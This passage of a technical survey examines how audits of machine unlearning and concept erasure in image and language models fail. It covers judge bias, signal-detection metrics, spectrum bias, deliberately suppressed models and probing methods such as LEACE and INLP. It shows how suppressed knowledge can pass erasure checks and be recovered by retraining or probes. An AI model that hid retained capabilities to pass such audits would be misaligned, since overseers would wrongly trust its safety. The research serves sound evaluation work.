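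Counting images without a person separately changes how some results look. On the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the judge found no full nudity in images from RECE. This would normally count as perfect erasure, but 36 of the images showed no person. Only the other 43 could have revealed residual nudity, and zero out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%, compared with 3.7% for zero out of 79. The usual image-quality checks barely detect this problem because they use harmless captions. RECE scored 0.255 for how well its images matched those captions, compared with 0.268 for the original model.

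Kil and colleagues produced a more extreme case with SLD, a method that steers images away from unsafe content, by removing its built-in limit and raising its strength far beyond normal use. At the highest setting, the strongest of SLD's four variants produced no fully nude images from 60 prompts, but 85% of its images were not relevant. The other three variants also produced no fully nude images, and 33% to 57% of their images were not relevant. All four would get a perfect score if they were judged only by the number of nude images.

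A ruined image is like the gibberish that some erased language models produce when asked about the forgotten topic. It provides no evidence about whether the model could draw the concept under other conditions, so it is a mistake to count it as successful erasure. The auditor can report the share of ruined images separately and calculate p from the rest. The remaining images may still be unrepresentative, because the prompts that evoke the concept most strongly may be the most likely to produce ruined images.

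However, an image labeled "not relevant" is not necessarily ruined. Kil and colleagues added noise during generation and found that all of EBSG's images in this category were coherent but had drifted from the prompt. A landscape in place of a nude figure may disappoint the user, but it is a reasonable result of erasure. A judge that separates coherent images from corrupted ones would be more useful here than one that only checks for a person.

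Image damage can also make a count too high. In some VisualErase images, the model itself generates a blur in place of explicit anatomy. NudeNet often flags these blurs, while Xiang and colleagues count them as successful suppression. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a vision-language classifier tended to label images with unclear faces as disturbing. A method that distorted faces while removing disturbing content could therefore seem to have failed. The direction of the error depends on the classifier and the concept, so researchers cannot assume that a count from damaged images is too low.

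### Choosing and checking a judge

Classifiers are usually judged against human labels, but people disagree about many of these images. Kil and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to sort 400 images covering eight kinds of harmful content into their four groups. They kept the 328 images that received at least three votes and compared the majority's choice with the label from Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision-language model they use as a judge. The two labels matched for 84% of the images about sexual content but only 45% of those about harassment.

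The judge labelled 32 of the 34 images that people had labelled "full" the same way, and wrongly gave that label to 53 of the other 294. With the log-linear correction, its d′ is about 2.4 and its c is about −0.3, which indicates a slight bias towards "present". The protocol in VisualErase is biased towards "absent". Both use vision-language judges, but this difference in bias could easily matter more than the choice between a vision-language model and NudeNet.

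The human study also shows why reusing a published error rate is risky. Its figures give H = 0.94 and F = 0.18. If those rates held for EBSG's images, 1.4% of which the judge labelled fully nude, the true rate would be −22%, which is impossible. F must therefore be much lower on those images than in the human study, which pooled eight kinds of content, some far more ambiguous than nudity.

Combining several detectors can increase sensitivity if they make different mistakes. Two detectors with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1 each have a d′ of 2.1. If their errors are independent, requiring both to flag an image gives H = 0.64 and F = 0.01, and accepting a flag from either gives H = 0.96 and F = 0.19. Both rules raise d′ to more than 2.6, but requiring both flags is much more conservative. Real detectors gain less, because a blurred or oddly posed figure can cause both to make the same mistake.

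Newer benchmarks have begun to test the classifier before using it. Liu and colleagues trained MultClf on both real and generated images, and it missed 1% of the generated nudes in their test. But it wrongly flagged 13% of the non-nude images from NudeNet's dataset, and the published test doesn't include images from erased models.

Chen and colleagues had people label about 8,000 images from four sets of prompts and compared three classifiers with those labels. They chose the classifier with the highest accuracy on four of five themes, such as violence and political content. Accuracy is misleading when a theme is rare. In the largest set, only 0.15% of the images were hateful, about seven in 4,703, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.85% accurate. Chen and colleagues found that one classifier, MHSC, was relatively accurate on hateful and political content because it seldom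 recognised either. Reporting H and F separately would have made this obvious. Their labelled images, like Liu and colleagues' test images, came from the original Stable Diffusion.

An auditor can avoid borrowing H and F by having people label a sample of each erased model's images, including some that the classifier did not flag. Suppose the classifier flags 50 of 1,000 images. People check all 50 and find the concept in 30. They also check 200 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find it in 4. At that rate, the classifier missed about 19 images among the 950, so an estimated 49 of the 1,000 images, or 4.9%, contain the concept. Checking only the flagged images would have given 3%.

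The labels on unflagged images limit the uncertainty most. If people found the concept in none of those 200, up to 1.5% of unflagged images could still contain it, or about 14 of the 950. An auditor who needs a tighter limit has to label more unflagged images, even though nearly all of them will lack the concept.

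## Testing the metrics on models whose training is known

Researchers can't see what a language model knows by looking at it, so to measure the error rates of a language audit, they need models whose training establishes whether they have the knowledge being tested. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 60 such models and used them to compare 12 metrics, each of which turns a model's behaviour on the forget set into a single number. In this test, the metric is the observer, each model is one trial, and the signal is knowledge of the forget set.

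### Thirty models that know and thirty that don't

Dorna and colleagues used the TOFU task in which a model has to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. All 60 models are versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that learned about the other 180 authors. Thirty also learned true facts about the 20, from TOFU's own questions and answers, from reworded answers or from long biographies. The other thirty learned nothing true about the 20. Some trained only on the 180 authors, some also saw the questions about the 20 with wrong answers, and some also read biographies of celebrities. Dorna and colleagues used each of these six training sets at five learning rates and saved every model after 5 and after 10 passes through the data.

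The models trained on wrong answers make the test harder. They have learned how answers about these authors usually sound and lack only the facts, so a metric that rewards familiar phrasing will give them high scores.

Dorna and colleagues call the AUC between the two groups a metric's "faithfulness". The table also gives the d′ that corresponds to each AUC, assuming normal distributions of equal width. The last two columns give scores from stress tests on erased models, where 1 is the best score. The four membership tests measure how well an attack separates forget-set texts from similar texts that the model never saw.

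| Metric | What it measures | AUC | d′ | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a reworded right answer, as a share of that plus a wrong answer's | 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership, LOSS | Attack using the probability of the whole text | 0.93 | 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership, Min-K | Attack using only the least probable tokens | 0.93 | 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
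| Membership, ZLib | LOSS adjusted for how compressible the text is | 0.92 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer the model must see to complete it exactly | 0.92 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly, given the ones before | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Overlap in wording, using paraphrases | 0.89 | 1.7 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
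| Jailbreak ROUGE | Overlap after a prompt that begins the answer for the model | 0.83 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership, Min-K++ | Min-K with each token's score standardised | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE | Overlap between the model's answer and the right one | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

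The Truth Ratio and Paraphrased Probability both use the probability of a reworded right answer, but their d′ values differ by a factor of three. This is probably because much of that probability comes from phrasing the right answer shares with the wrong ones, which the Truth Ratio cancels out by comparing right and wrong answers. ROUGE has a weakness similar to that of Paraphrased Probability, because a model can match most of the words in a sentence about an author's birthplace and still name the wrong city.

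For each metric, Dorna and colleagues then chose the threshold that classified the most models correctly. Since the groups are equal in size, this rule treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and assumes that half of the audited models have the knowledge. With a d′ of 1.1, the best possible accuracy is about 72%. If 80% of erased models retain the knowledge, as in the earlier example, about 61% of ROUGE's "absent" verdicts at this threshold would be wrong.

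### What 60 models can settle

An AUC estimated from two groups of 30 models is imprecise. By the usual approximation, an AUC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.06, so its 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.91, which corresponds to a d′ between 0.6 and 1.9. For an AUC of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.03. The data therefore can't establish whether the Truth Ratio is better than Extraction Strength, but it is probably better than ROUGE.

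Even these standard errors are too small, because the 30 models in each group aren't independent. Half are earlier snapshots of the other half. Counting each pair as one model raises the standard error for ROUGE to 0.08. All 60 models also share a base model and a set of invented authors, so the standard errors don't include how much the results would vary with a different base model or topic.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) later used the same design to compare 20 metrics, including its own Unlearning Depth Score, and got somewhat different results. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.72 instead of 0.79, and Exact Memorization had 0.82 instead of 0.90. The Truth Ratio stayed at 0.95. The changes are one or two standard errors, though differences in how the two teams computed the metrics may also have contributed.

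Groups of this size are least informative about rare errors. With 30 clean models, the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate we can observe is one in 30, or 3.3%. If a metric raises no false alarms, its true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. The same arithmetic applies to misses, which matter more when the knowledge is dangerous.

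Two metrics with the same AUC can differ in how many clean models they let an auditor clear. Suppose metric A scores half of the models that still have the capability above every clean model but can't tell the other half from clean ones. Metric B scores half of the clean models below every model that still has the capability but can't tell the other half from those models. Both have an AUC of 0.75. If the auditor can't accept any misses, they can't clear any models with A, but they can correctly clear half of the clean ones with B.

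*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership attacks tend to resemble A. Researchers design these attacks to raise very few false alarms, whereas someone checking an erasure needs very few misses. The membership tests' AUCs of 0.92 and 0.93 may therefore overstate how well they test for erasure.

### Spectrum bias

A more serious problem is that none of the 60 models has gone through erasure. Thirty know the facts and express them freely, and the other thirty never learned them. An auditor has to distinguish a model that doesn't know the facts from one that knows them but has stopped expressing them, and comparing these models doesn't test that.

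Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A blood test may separate patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers almost perfectly, but do badly on the people doctors send for testing, whose tumours are small if they have any. The same test does worse on this group because small tumours put the signal distribution closer to the no-signal distribution.

An audit could miss most models whose knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. Suppose a metric has an AUC of 0.95, so that models with the knowledge score on average 2.33 standard deviations above models without it. If suppression lowers a model's score by two standard deviations without removing any knowledge, d′ falls to 0.33 and the AUC to 0.59. A threshold halfway between the two original means would flag 88% of the unsuppressed models with the knowledge but only about 20% of the suppressed ones. It would still flag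 12% of the models without the knowledge.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) calibrates its measure of knowledge without training any models. It compares questions about Harry Potter, which is covered extensively in language models' training data, with questions about the fictional authors in TOFU, whom a model encounters only if it is fine-tuned on them. This avoids retraining a model from scratch without a topic, but it has the same spectrum problem, because it again compares well-known facts with facts absent from training. The two sets of questions may also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge.

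### Stress tests on erased models

Dorna and colleagues did run their stress tests on erased models, roughly 400 of them produced by eight erasure methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that the metric classified as having forgotten and that had lost no more than 20% of their general ability. They then tried to expose any knowledge the metric had missed.

One test quantized the model, storing its weights at a lower precision of four bits each. This can undo an erasure that changed the weights only slightly. The robustness score is the metric's value before quantization divided by its value afterwards, capped at 1, so it falls when the knowledge seems to return.

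The other test was relearning, in which the erased model and a reference model each trained on the forget set once more. The score is the reference model's gain on the metric divided by the erased model's gain, again capped at 1. If the reference model's Truth Ratio rises by 0.1 and the erased model's by 0.4, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the erased model still had much of the knowledge when its Truth Ratio indicated successful erasure.

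The Truth Ratio had the highest AUC of all 12 metrics, but its average score on this test was only 0.43. Spectrum bias would produce this pattern. Extraction Strength scored 0.68 on the test and ranked first when Dorna and colleagues combined all the scores.

These tests only partly answer the objection. Nobody knows which of the 400 models truly lost the knowledge, so the tests can't provide a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or a d′. Each metric is also tested on a different set of models, because its threshold determines which ones are included. A metric can also score well because it is insensitive. Paraphrased Probability has the best relearning score, 0.98, but the worst AUC. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that a metric with a constant value would be perfectly robust, which is why they combine robustness with the AUC.

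Lee and colleagues add that the formulas penalise changes in only one direction. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score regardless of what it knows. The original formula doesn't count this as instability. When they penalised changes in both directions, the relearning score fell to 0.20 for ROUGE and 0.23 for the Truth Ratio, and rose to 0.77 for Extraction Strength.

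### Models suppressed on purpose

The direct remedy for spectrum bias is to build models that are known to be suppressed. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) did this with two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. The models first learned the birth cities of invented people, chosen from 12 cities. Kaleem then used NPO to erase 48 of these people while freezing the lower layers. Activations in the frozen layers stayed identical to those of the original model, so the information about the cities must still have been there. For comparison, Kaleem retrained models from the same starting point without the 48 people.

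Kaleem computed an AUC over the 48 people to compare a suppressed model with a never-taught one. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.55 for the models' answers, and between 0.51 and 0.58 for their answers to reworded questions. With 48 people on each side, the standard error is about 0.06, so none of these values differs clearly from chance. The design partly explains this result, because Kaleem stopped each erasure once accuracy on the 48 people had fallen to 15% or less, close to the 8% expected from guessing. Developers create the same situation when they stop erasing a capability once their benchmark shows success.

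Unexpectedly, the suppressed models gave the right city a lower probability than the never-taught model did. In GPT-2, the average log-probability was −9 for the never-taught model and −28 and −46 for two suppressed models. The AUC for this measure was between 0.10 and 0.17, which corresponds to a d′ between about −1.8 and −1.4. An audit that treats a low probability as a sign of forgetting would therefore be more likely to pass the suppressed models than the never-taught one. Among the 60 models of Dorna and colleagues, none of which was suppressed, the answer's probability had an AUC of 0.82 in the usual direction.

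An auditor with a reference model could flag probabilities that are too low as well as too high. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), which judged 820 erasure attempts against retrained references, provides some support for this approach. Kaleem cites its finding that some erased models passed a check of their internal activations but assigned the forgotten facts probabilities about 17 times lower than a model that never learned them did.

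However, a very low probability may show only that an erasure took place. Every model that Kaleem put through erasure had one, including those erased with ordinary NPO and RMU, whose true state is unknown. Some of the drop came from general damage, since the suppressed GPT-2 models also gave lower probabilities to the cities of people they had never learned about. Kaleem has no model that went through erasure and verifiably lost the facts, so the experiment can't show whether such a model would also have a very low probability.

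Measures that go beyond the model's answers separated the suppressed models from the never-taught ones better. Probes of the internal activations had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.91. Retraining on half of the forgotten people and measuring the gain on the other half gave AUCs between 0.65 and 0.80.

But these measures gave conflicting results for models erased in the ordinary way. After NPO on either model, or RMU on Qwen3, probes found about as little as in a never-taught model, but retraining brought the facts back faster than a never-taught model learned them. The suppressed models may be unusually easy to probe, because freezing the lower layers leaves the information exactly where it was. Real erasure methods may hide it in other ways.

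### Extending the test to images and text

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, and used a benchmark of questions about people. There were again six training sets, three with the target facts and three without, at five learning rates each. The table compares the metrics that both studies tested.

| Metric | AUC, text only | AUC, images and text | Relearning, text only | Relearning, images and text |
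|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Membership, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Membership, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Membership, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Membership, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

ROUGE rises from last of the seven to second. The Truth Ratio no longer has the highest AUC, but it has the best relearning score of all 13 metrics in the new study. A metric's performance on one kind of model is evidently a poor predictor of its performance on another, and thresholds are even less likely to transfer.

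The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a reference model had the highest AUC, 0.991. It has an advantage, because the reference model appears to have been trained on one of the three training sets that lack the target facts. BLEU, another measure of overlapping wording, had an AUC of 0.91 and ranked first when Chen and colleagues combined it with robustness.

Multiple-choice accuracy had an AUC of only 0.60. If the five learning rates and three training sets count as 15 independent models per group, the standard error is about 0.10, so the metric may be no better than chance. The low AUC may be partly due to the models, because even a perfect test of erasure has almost nothing to detect if training on the facts does little to improve the answers. In a comparison of erasure methods on the same benchmark, a model trained on the target facts answered 38.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly,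 and the reference model answered 36.7%. On a second set of questions about the same people, the trained model scored 27.3% and the reference model 40.4%.

The comparison of erasure methods has a related problem with its overall score, which combines forgetting, general ability and resistance to attack. The model with no erasure scored 0.622, higher than three of the ten methods and close to the best score of 0.647.

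Testing on models whose training is known can also show that a test doesn't work. When Chen and colleagues probed for the target facts, they detected slightly less knowledge in the model trained on those facts than in the reference model. They therefore left probing out of the robustness scores for metrics but kept it in those for erasure methods. Without the known models, they might have mistaken low probing results for successful erasure.

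### Networks whose knowledge is visible in the weights

In very small networks, researchers can check what erasure did by looking at the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to evaluate logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs divided into four groups of four, called clauses, and the network should output yes if every input in at least one clause is true. Each clause stands in for a concept. Earlier work had shown that the clauses can be read from such a network's weights. Some neurons have strongly positive weights on exactly the inputs of a clause and push the output toward yes, while others suppress false alarms.

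Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. They used gradient ascent to train the network to get that clause wrong. For the task-vector method, they trained a copy further on the clause, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted that change from the original network's weights. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the clause. They tuned each method so that the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others.

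All three would pass an audit that only counts hits on the erased clause, but the weights show that only distillation removed it. Kodama and colleagues used cosine distance to compare the clause's weights before and after erasure. This distance is 0 when two sets of weights point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. It was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after the task-vector method, but about 1 after distillation. Cosine distance ignores the size of the weights, so the two methods that edited the original network could have weakened the clause's influence while leaving its pattern intact.

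The researchers then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs on three kinds of data. The table shows how often a network again recognised at least 80% of the examples of the erased clause, and the median number of epochs this took.

| Data used for retraining | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased clause only | 100% (7 epochs) | 100% (10 epochs) | 100% (17 epochs) |
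| Other clauses only | 46% (37 epochs) | 83% (14 epochs) | 0% |
| All clauses | 100% (9 epochs) | 100% (10 epochs) | 0% |

The weights show whether each network still has the clause, so these figures can be read as hit rates and false-alarm rates. Recovering the clause is a hit in networks erased with gradient ascent or the task-vector method, which left it in place, and a false alarm in distilled networks, which lost it. Retraining on the erased clause alone brings it back in every network, even those that had lost it, so whether it returns doesn't distinguish the two states. The speed of recovery is more informative, since the distilled networks took about twice as long. Retraining on the other clauses alone produces no false alarms but misses more than half of the networks erased with gradient ascent. Retraining on all the clauses separates the two states perfectly.

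That perfect separation may depend on the settings. The learning rate for retraining was 50 times lower than for distillation, and a longer run or a higher rate might have taught the distilled networks the clause too. The recovery results also give only the share of examples recognised, not the false-alarm rate on inputs that satisfy no clause, so a network that had simply become more likely to output yes would count as recovered.

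Surprisingly, retraining on other clauses could restore the erased one. Kodama and colleagues tested whether the weights were drifting at random or returning along the path that erasure had taken. In networks erased with the task-vector method, an average of more than 90% of the change lay along that path, whereas random changes would give about 30% to 40% for clauses of four to eight inputs. But the figure was almost as high for clauses that had not been erased, so retraining seems to restore the network's earlier weights generally rather than the missing concept specifically.

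These networks are far simpler than a language model, whose neurons usually mix many concepts. The success of distillation is also easy to explain, because the new network started from random weights and was never trained on the erased clause. It is in effect a reference model, and training one this way for a large language model could take much of the compute that erasure is supposed to save.

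## What can be read from a model's internal states

Kodama and colleagues could tell from a tiny network's weights whether a concept was still there. Language models are too complex for that, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the text or image that produced them. If the probe can predict the erased information, the activations contain it, even when the model's answers don't show it.

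A probe can raise a false alarm by finding information that the model doesn't use, or that a model never trained on the erased material would also have. It can also miss information that is present in a form it can't detect. Both errors are well documented in research on concept erasure, which tries to remove an attribute such as gender from a network's activations, often so that later decisions can't depend on it.

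### Removing what a linear probe can read

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), a way to defeat such probes. The researcher trains a linear probe to predict an attribute, then deletes the direction in activation space that the probe relied on. A new probe can often still beat chance by using other directions, so the researcher repeats both steps.

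*LEACE* (2023) replaced this loop with a single calculation, based on a theorem about averages. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the class averages then differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, this removes a single direction. When the LEACE paper tested erasing 18 parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

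Two classes can have the same average activation and still differ. Suppose an activation is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe can't fully separate the classes, but a probe that squares the activation separates them perfectly. Tests with a single threshold had the same weakness in the 2023 unlearning competition.

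He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information about an attribute remains after LEACE erases it. They took the embeddings (final activations) that four image models produced for photographs of faces, erased attributes one at a time, and tried to recover each with a linear probe and with a small neural network. The table gives the range across the four models.

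| Probe | AUC after LEACE | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear, on new faces | 0.538 to 0.554 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Small neural network, on new faces | 0.863 to 0.903 | 1.5 to 1.8 |

The theorem guarantees the result in the first row, so that result is not evidence that the attribute is gone. The neural network could still recover most attributes well. Among faces that shared a second attribute, attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their pre-erasure advantage over chance.

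The choice of baseline can hide a leak as well. He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, imagining a hospital that wants to share embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess who had a tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with only the embeddings reached a lower AUC of 0.804, so an auditor who compared the two figures would conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. Yet an attacker who had the embeddings and also knew the diagnosis could identify which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771.

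For linear probes, this conflict is unavoidable. If tubes are more common among patients with collapsed lungs, and the two diagnoses have different average embeddings, then patients with and without tubes will also have different average embeddings. An eraser that keeps the diagnosis linearly readable can cancel that difference only by leaving an opposite one among patients who share a diagnosis. With LEACE, the cancellation also reduced a linear probe's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis brought this back to 0.865, but the nonlinear attacker could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.767.

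### An adversary at chance

Another approach trains a network and a probe against each other. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and a probe to predict the author's race from the network's activations. The race labels were a proxy based on dialect and location. Each training step improved the probe and also adjusted the network to make race harder for the probe to predict. The data were balanced, so a guess would be right half the time.

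After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete erasure. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time on the same test tweets, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is half a percentage point, so 56.0% is far above chance. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers scored 57.3% to 63.1%, although the adversaries were again close to 50%.

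For an unbiased observer who judges one tweet at a time, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), so the fresh classifier had a d′ of about 0.30. Without adversarial training, a classifier was right 64.5% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.74. Adversarial training had therefore removed more than half of the sensitivity, although judging by the adversary's score it had removed all of it. The network had probably learned to defeat the adversary's particular weights, and a fresh classifier learned different ones. Larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

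### A probe that relies on the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even a perfectly accurate probe can be a bad guide to what should be removed. They consider a case that should be easy, in which some activations depend only on the concept and predict it with 100% accuracy, while others depend only on the network's main task. They prove that the probe may still use the task activations if these are correlated with the concept in the hardest examples.

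A probe trained to detect one feature can also use another that adds nothing to its accuracy. Suppose two numbers describe each person in a dataset of nurses and surgeons. The gender feature is positive for women and negative for men, with a size of 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and 3 for everyone else. The profession feature is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. A probe that uses only the gender feature classifies everyone's gender correctly, and the nearest examples are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both features equally is also always correct, but its nearest examples are 1.41 units away. Long training with the usual losses leads to the wider margin between the boundary and the nearest examples, so it produces the second probe.

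If INLP deletes the second probe's direction, only the difference between the two features is left. That difference is zero for female nurses and male surgeons, but it still reveals the gender of everyone else. Another round deletes the difference too, which leaves no information about either gender or profession.

Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. They applied INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing the concept should have left accuracy unchanged. On synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to chance. The same happened when classifiers had to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the concept, whenever the concept was correlated with the task. Stopping INLP early could make a classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. In one case, changing the concept in the text then shifted the classifier's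 predictions by about 25 percentage points.

Correlation also makes a probe's score hard to interpret. If the task label matches the concept 80% of the time, a probe can reach 80% accuracy from the task's features alone. An auditor who sees 80% after an attempted removal can't tell whether the concept's own features are still there. Such a correlation doesn't explain Elazar and Goldberg's result, because sentiment and race were unrelated in their balanced data. Kumar and colleagues' separate objection to that result is that a network can carry information it never uses.

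How much that objection matters depends on the purpose of erasure. If a hiring system does not use the gender information in its activations, its decisions may be fair. This is less reassuring for a developer worried about weapons, because an attacker might get the model to use information that it currently does not use.

### Controls and stronger erasers

One reply to these criticisms is to give the probe a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrarily assigned labels, which the activations should not encode. Its accuracy on these labels shows how well it can do by memorising, and is somewhat like a false-alarm rate. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on arbitrary ones, the 90% is weak evidence that the model encodes the real labels. Control tasks don't answer Kumar and colleagues' criticism, though, because arbitrary labels are unrelated to the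 main task and so can't show whether a probe relies on correlated features.

A different control tests whether the model uses the information. *LEACE* erases part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, random deletion left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte, while the paper's method raised it to 1.73, which is good evidence that the model relies on the information. An older method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24. The extra loss probably reflects damage to other features, so using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

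Researchers have also built erasers to defeat nonlinear probes, although *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that measures how strongly functions of the activations, including nonlinear ones, correlate with functions of the attribute. In the earlier example with values of −1, 0 and +1, the activation is uncorrelated with the class but its square is correlated, so the statistic is above zero. With a suitable family of functions, the statistic is zero only if activations and attribute are independent, in which case no probe could succeed. The method reduces the statistic in small steps to preserve the information the main task needs. Akbari and colleagues found that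 earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly readable.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to erase an attribute from activations and another to rebuild the originals from the erased activations plus the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased activations are independent of the attribute, the erasure has removed the attribute and nothing else. But the theorem assumes that everything else in the activations is independent of the attribute, which isn't true of gender and profession. Training on a limited sample may also never achieve the perfect rebuilding and independence that the theorem requires. Simai and colleagues therefore still test their results with nonlinear probes.

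*LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear probe from recovering information without damaging the activations is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, activations could hold information in effectively encrypted form, which no feasible probe could read. An auditor therefore cannot treat the failure of any set of probes as proof of removal.

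### What a retrained network already has

Probing an erased model requires a reference model, just as testing its answers does. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) erased whole classes from image classifiers. They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer, the probe, on its last features, using labelled images of every class. The table shows how accurately the probe recognised the erased classes. The erased classifiers correctly labelled fewer than 10% of the images from those classes, and usually close to none.

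| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 classes erased | CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the erased classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn (random labels, most relevant weights only) | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| UNSIR (noise, then repair) | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.1% |
| SCRUB (diverging from the original on erased images) | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
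| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus ordinary training) | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that most erasure methods leave the forgotten information in the network. However, their probe also recognised the erased classes in retrained networks that had never seen them, so the evidence looks stronger than it is when the only comparison is with the original classifiers. This can happen because features learned from other images are useful for new ones, and because the probe itself learns the class from labelled examples. Counting a high probe score as residual knowledge would therefore raise a false alarm on the retrained CIFAR networks.

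When a single class is erased, the evidence that more information remains than in a retrained network is mixed. On CIFAR-10, three of the five methods leave more readable information than retraining does and two leave less. On CIFAR-100, all five leave less. The evidence is much stronger for the 20 erased classes of Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe recognises 55% to 61% of the images in the erased networks and only 30% in the retrained one.

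The CIFAR-100 column has a further problem. Gao and colleagues also applied the erasure methods to the last layer alone, which left the features unchanged. Most of these classifiers did about as well on the usual measures as the fully erased ones, but their knowledge of the class is certain to be suppressed rather than gone. A probe of their features must give the same result as for the original network, 75.0%. This is lower than the 85.2% for the network that was never trained on the class, so by this measure a suppressed network appears to contain less knowledge of the class than one that never had any.

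The cause may be response bias. Accuracy on the erased class is a hit rate, but the probe also produces false alarms when it assigns images of other classes to the erased class. On the retrained CIFAR-10 network, adding the probe reduced accuracy on the other nine classes from 94.7% to 90.5%, as would happen if it assigned images to the erased class too readily. Measuring AUC for the erased class against the others would remove this bias.

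The experiments show how a network can fail to recognise a class that its features still separate from the others. In a fully trained classifier, each class's weights in the last layer point toward the average feature of that class. After erasure, the retained classes' weights stay aligned with their average features, but the erased class's weights turn away from theirs. Gao and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, gradient ascent completely reverses the direction of the erased class's weights. Zheng and colleagues produced a similar suppression by lowering a class's constant, but here the weights change direction.

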